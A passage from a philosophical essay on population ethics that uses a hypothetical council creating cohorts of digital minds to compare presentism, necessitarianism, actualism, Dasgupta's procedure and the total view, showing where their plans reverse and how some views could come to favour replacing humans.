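| Favour the incumbents or share with everyone? | All three groups | D 20, C 18 | D |

The council plans A, then C, then D, and ends with the outcome it ranked last at each of the first three nodes. Humans get 6, but would have had 10 if the council had created no minds. The first cohort gets 5, but would have had 8 under the plan the council had when it created the second cohort.

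A necessitarian could deny that her verdicts are inconsistent. She ranks outcomes relative to the available options, and creating the first cohort makes S unavailable. "A is the best of these five" and "C is the best of the four that remain" do not contradict each other. She could add that the council will have no regrets, because once everyone counts, D is the best of all five outcomes. Neither reply answers the humans' complaint. They were the only people who counted at the start, and the council, acting for their sake, has left them worse off than if it had done nothing.

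A presentist or necessitarian council that foresaw its own reversals would expect the sequence to end at B, with 8 for humans, so it would create no minds. Nicholas Agar reached a similar conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom report that he opposed creating "posthumans" partly because their claims to resources could override ours.

Giving partial weight to minds outside the class removes the reversals only if the weight is high. If the weight is w, at the first node A scores 12 + w, C scores 9 + 9w and D scores 6 + 14w. The plans change as follows.

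| Weight w | Plan at the start | Plan once the first cohort exists | Choice once the second cohort exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/8 | A | C | D |
| Between 3/8 and 3/5 | C | C | D |
| Between 3/5 and 3/4 | D | C | D |
| Above 3/4 | D | D | D |

If the weight w is between 3/5 and 3/4, the council abandons its original plan and later returns to it. The reversals stop only when w is above 3/4, which brings the view close to the total view. The reversals do the most damage at low weights. If w is below 2/7, the council ends with an outcome it originally ranked below creating no minds.

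### A cohort that is coming anyway

Presentism and necessitarianism imply different choices if the first cohort is certain to exist. Suppose another developer will create that cohort next year whatever the council does, and the council can only decide how to divide resources. The possible outcomes are then A and B. The council passes a law this year and reviews it once the minds exist.

A presentist council counts only humans this year, so it passes a law that favours them, by 12 to 8. At the review it also counts the first cohort and repeals the law, by 15 to 13. A necessitarian council counts the cohort from the beginning, because those minds will exist under either law. It decides to share, by 15 to 13, and has no reason to change its mind at the review.

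Unlike the necessitarian council, the presentist council also has a reason, before the minds arrive, to make its law hard to repeal. The parents in Broome's example likewise had a reason, by their own ranking, to settle how to divide their resources before they conceived a second child.

However, necessitarianism is stable here only because nobody can prevent the cohort from existing. Suppose the council gains the power to shut the developer down. S is now an option, so the cohort no longer exists on every option and only humans count. The council prefers A, which gives humans 12, to S, which gives them 10, so it passes the law that favours humans and lets the developer go ahead. Once the minds exist, the council can no longer prevent their existence, so they count, and it repeals the law. The reversal returns because of a power the council never used, just as Rosa's unused option to discard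 her embryo weakened Sami's claim to the drug.

### Keeping the original class

The council could avoid these reversals by deciding at the start that only humans will ever count. In the original case, it would then create the first cohort and favour humans, since A would still score 12 at the second node, against 9 for C and 8 for B. But the minds in the first cohort would exist by then, and they would get 1 instead of 7 in B so that humans could have 12 instead of 8.

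*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a paper on the design of artificial agents, discusses a similar problem with preferences that change over time. It cites a result that if an agent's preferences must be consistent over time and meet some mild conditions, the preferences of the first period are decisive for all later periods, which is called a first-period dictatorship. It presents this as a strong case against using consistency over time to determine long-term policy, because we would like to care about value at every stage. The result concerns preferences, not whose interests count, but a fixed class has a similar effect, since those who exist at the first node keep their priority permanently.

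Presentism itself gives no reason to fix the class at that node, because every node is the present when the council reaches it. If the council fixes the class at the second node instead, it ends at C and leaves the second cohort with 1 when it could have had 9.

The council would also have to explain why the order in which minds came to exist should matter so much. Shulman and Bostrom endorse Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier principle that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. The council could accept equal status and still claim that humans owe more to members of their own community. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could join that community, for example as advisers, administrators or factory workers.

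### Actual minds

An actualist council counts everyone who exists in the history it brings about. The next table shows how it would judge each outcome if that outcome were going to happen.

| What happens | Who counts | Score of what happens | Best available score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Humans | 10 | 12, in A | Wrong |
| A | Humans and the first cohort | 13 | 17, in C | Wrong |
| B | Humans and the first cohort | 15 | 17, in C | Wrong |
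| C | All three groups | 18 | 20, in D | Wrong |
| D | All three groups | 20 | 20, in D | Right |

A council that creates no minds acts wrongly, because A would have been better for humans. But choosing A would also have been wrong, because the first cohort would then have counted and C would have been better. The council can avoid wrongdoing only by creating both cohorts and leaving humans with 6. Similarly, Wilma could avoid wrongdoing only by having a child and making herself much worse off.

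Actualism does not reverse in this case. If the council is going to choose D, all three groups count from the start and D is the best plan at every node. The problem is normative variance, since a council that is going to stop at S ought to follow the plan leading to A instead. In Gustafsson's Case Three, no sequence of choices complies with the theory at every node, which he calls being "sequentially unsatisfiable". Here one sequence complies, but it is the worst for humans.

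These verdicts assume that the council compares whole plans. If it instead uses backward induction and predicts that creating any minds would lead to D, it is right to stop at S, because humans are then the only people who count, and they get 10 under S but 6 under D. However, A would have given them 12. Gustafsson objected to this kind of loss in Case One.

### Comparing outcomes in pairs

Comparativism's verdict on any two outcomes doesn't depend on when the council asks, but its verdicts form a cycle. A is better than S, because humans get 12 rather than 10. S is better than B, because humans get 10 rather than 8. B is better than A, because the humans and the first cohort, who exist in both, together get 15 rather than 13.

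This circle has the same structure as Broome's example of parents deciding whether to have a second child. He expresses the idea behind these rankings as a "constituency condition". Under this condition, if one history contains everyone in another plus some extra people with good lives, which history is better depends only on how good each is for the people in both. Broome thinks logic alone rules out a circle in which each outcome is better than the next, so he concludes that the condition is false. But he also suspects our intuitions are in some disarray, since parents in this position might not know what to do.

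The five outcomes form a larger circle, in which A is better than S, B than A, C than B, D than C, and S than D. Whichever outcome the council chooses, another is better. If it keeps switching to an outcome better than the one it was heading for, it can go from S through A, B and C to D. Each switch would be an improvement, yet the council would end with something worse than S, without any of its comparisons having changed.

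### Two ways to stop, and one to continue

Dasgupta's two-stage procedure first keeps only the best outcome for each possible population. A and B have the same population, as do C and D, so this eliminates A and C, which have the lower totals. The council then compares S, B and D, giving full weight to those who already exist and a weight of t to everyone else.

If t is 0, the council chooses S, which scores 10, compared with 8 for B and 6 for D. Humans give up the 12 they could have had in A, and no one else loses anything because no one else exists, but humans avoid creating minds only to treat them badly.

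Under this procedure, the council can still reverse its plan at higher values of t. When t is 0.4, D scores 11.6, B 10.8 and S 10, so the council creates the first cohort, planning to create the second and share with everyone. But once the first cohort exists, its minds count in full. B then scores 15 and D only 14.6, so the council shares with the first cohort and doesn't create the second.

| Weight t | Plan at the start | Plan once the first cohort exists | Final outcome |
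|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/7 | S | The council never reaches this point | S |
| Between 2/7 and 4/9 | D | B | B |
| Above 4/9 | D | D | D |

The humans were prepared to create both cohorts, but after the first arrives, the enlarged population prefers not to create the second. The humans have less reason to regret this reversal than Eva had when she and Finn decided against having Gina, because by the council's original weights, B is still better than creating no minds, by 10.8 to 10.

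Harm minimisation also selects S. Across the five outcomes, the highest possible totals are 12 for humans, 8 for the first cohort and 9 for the second. The harm in an outcome is the sum of the shortfalls from these maximums among those who exist in it, which is 2 in S, 7 in A, 5 in B, 11 in C and 9 in D. This protects the humans, but it counts against creating the first cohort even in B, where the cohort's members have lives worth living and their total is only 1 unit below its maximum.

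Under the total view, the council chooses D at every node because D has the highest sum. Its plan never changes, but humans must accept 6 instead of 10 so that the council can create minds that no one already alive needed.

### Why a single ranking never reverses

The total view's stability follows from a general result. Suppose a view ranks the available outcomes from best to worst, possibly with ties, and keeps the same ranking at every node. Suppose also that the agent learns nothing new. At the first node, the view recommends a plan leading to an outcome x that is at least as good as every other available outcome. It will never reject the rest of that plan, for the following reasons.

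1. Each choice can close off outcomes but cannot add any, so every outcome available at a later node was already available at the first.
2. As long as the agent follows the plan, x remains available.
3. Since x is at least as good as everything available at the first node, it is at least as good as everything available later.
4. The view still uses the same ranking, so it cannot prefer another outcome to x.

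If another outcome ties with x, the view may allow the agent to switch but will not require her to. If she departs from the plan for some other reason, she should, on this view, choose the remaining outcome that is highest in the original ranking.

The third step relies on a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property α. Dasgupta's procedure violated it when losing an unchosen option changed the parents' decision. Choosing by a single ranking always satisfies it. Necessitarianism can violate it, because removing an option such as S can change who counts. A presentist ranking can reverse even if no option disappears. In the version with the other developer, A and B are both available before and after the first cohort arrives, but their presentist ranking changes.

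Broome also discusses a related condition, property β, which common intuitions about having children violate. If the couple he describes can have a child at level 2, they are not permitted to have her at level 1, but they are permitted to remain childless. A plan that was permissible at the start remains permissible as other options disappear, so no reversal occurs. But if the couple first give up the chance to have the child at level 2, having her at level 1 becomes permissible.

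The proof makes no assumption about who counts or how much, so it covers the view that only humans ever count, the total view, and the view that ranks outcomes by average well-being. If the three groups are equally large, the average is highest in S, so on that last view, the council creates no minds. Even a ranking that put the most miserable outcome first would never reverse, so stability is not enough to make a view plausible.

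An incomplete ranking can also keep a permitted plan permitted, but it may allow the agent to depart from that plan. On critical-band utilitarianism, with a band from zero upwards, B is better than A, D is better than C, and no other pair is ranked. The council could permissibly plan to stop at B, then permissibly create the second cohort and end at D. Humans would get 6 instead of the 8 they expected, although the theory never required the council to abandon its plan.

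### Stability without a single ranking

A view with a single ranking avoids reversals, but a view whose ranking changes can avoid them too, if the changes don't affect its choice. Suppose A gave the first cohort 6 instead of 1. Under presentism, the plan at the start would still be A, with 12 for humans. Once the first cohort existed, A would score 18, against 17 for C, 15 for B and 11 for D. The ranking would have changed, but A would still be best. A view avoids reversals as long as each new ranking places the planned outcome at least as high as every other outcome still available.

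Actualism avoids reversals in another way. Its ranking of the five outcomes can differ from one history to another, but within any one history the council judges by the same ranking throughout.

A council could also practise resolute choice and keep to A because that was its plan, although it now ranks C higher. In the case of Amy and Bobby, Thornley asked for whose sake the agent should stick to a plan, and there was no good answer. The council can answer that it is for the humans' sake, because they get 12 under A and 9 under C. But the first cohort gets 1 under A instead of 8, and a presentist or necessitarian who counts its members fully at that point would need a reason to let the earlier plan outweigh their loss.

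The table shows how the views do in the original case, except where it mentions the other developer.

| Reading or view | Does its plan reverse? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism, re-evaluated | Yes, from A to C to D; also when another developer creates the first cohort | Humans get 6 when they could have had 10 |
| Necessitarianism, re-evaluated | Yes, from A to C to D; not when the first cohort is certain to exist | The same loss, and an unused power to prevent a cohort can weaken its claims |
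| Either reading, with the class fixed at humans | No | The first cohort gets 1 because its interests never count |
| Actualism, comparing whole plans | No | Creating no minds is wrong, and the only right choice leaves humans with 6 |
| Comparativism | No pairwise verdict changes, but there is no best plan | The council needs a further rule to choose at all |
| Dasgupta's procedure, t = 0 | No, it stops at S | The well-being of new minds is no reason to create them, however good their lives |
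| Dasgupta's procedure, t = 0.4 | Yes, from D to B | The first cohort's arrival prevents the creation of the second |
| Harm minimisation | No, it stops at S | Lives worth living count against an outcome if they could have been better |
| Total view | No | Humans lose 4 units for the sake of minds that need not have existed |

### Replacing humans

In the cohort case, humans survive whatever the council does. An online discussion of Dasgupta's view covers cases in which the new population may replace the old one, starting with an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. A million people at level 100 can stay as they are, rise to 101 by adding 99 million people at level 1, or add the same 99 million with everyone at level 3. In a single choice, presentists and necessitarians favour the option that puts the original million at 101. But if they create the extra people first and then re-evaluate,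 they favour the equal outcome, because its total welfare is 300 million rather than 200 million. Each of the original people then ends up 97 units worse off than at the start, although the extra people were added to make them 1 unit better off.

A second example involves artificial minds. The figures are for each individual.

| Future | 8 billion humans now alive | 1 trillion future humans | 10 trillion artificial minds | 1 trillion more artificial minds |
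|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | do not exist | do not exist |
| Minds serve humans | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | do not exist |
| Minds replace humans | 10 | do not exist | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the third future, the humans now alive are killed, and the artificial minds are not copies of them. The total view, weak actualism and harm minimisation all favour this future. Presentists and necessitarians count only the 8 billion people now alive, so in a single choice they favour the future in which artificial minds serve humans. Their two readings therefore seem to protect humanity from replacement.

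If the choice comes in two steps and the class of those who count can change, both readings can recommend creating digital minds for the benefit of existing humans and then favour killing those humans. Suppose humans create the 10 trillion minds, intending them to be servants, and must soon afterwards decide whether to replace humanity. The minds now exist and will exist whichever option is chosen, so both readings count them. Among the people and minds who count, keeping the humans alive gives a total of 26 trillion, while replacing them gives about 100,000 trillion, so both readings favour replacement. A moral rule against killing could prevent this, but it would have to come from outside the two readings.

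The version of Dasgupta's procedure that groups outcomes by the number of people in them does better. The two futures with artificial minds have equal populations, so the procedure compares them first and eliminates the one with servants. The humans-only future then beats the replacement future, because existing people are at 1,000 rather than 10. If the procedure groups outcomes by identity instead, it does not eliminate the future with servants, because the two populations differ in a trillion of their members. The future with servants then wins, and the sequence leading to replacement can begin.

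Even grouping by number is fragile, since one extra mind in the replacement future would make the populations unequal. A more robust first stage, suggested in the discussion, would eliminate any outcome that several impersonal theories all rank below another. If these theories are the total view and the average view, both rank replacement above servitude, where the average is 184 rather than about 9,993. But both also rank replacement above humans alone, where the average is 1,000 and the total is much lower. The revised first stage therefore eliminates both futures in which humans survive before anyone considers the interests of existing people.

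Adding critical-level utilitarianism as a third theory could support the future with humans alone. This theory counts each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level, and it ranks humans alone above replacement if that level is higher than about 10,900. But it would then count creating a life at 10,000 as making the world worse, even though such a life is five times as good as the best human life in these futures.
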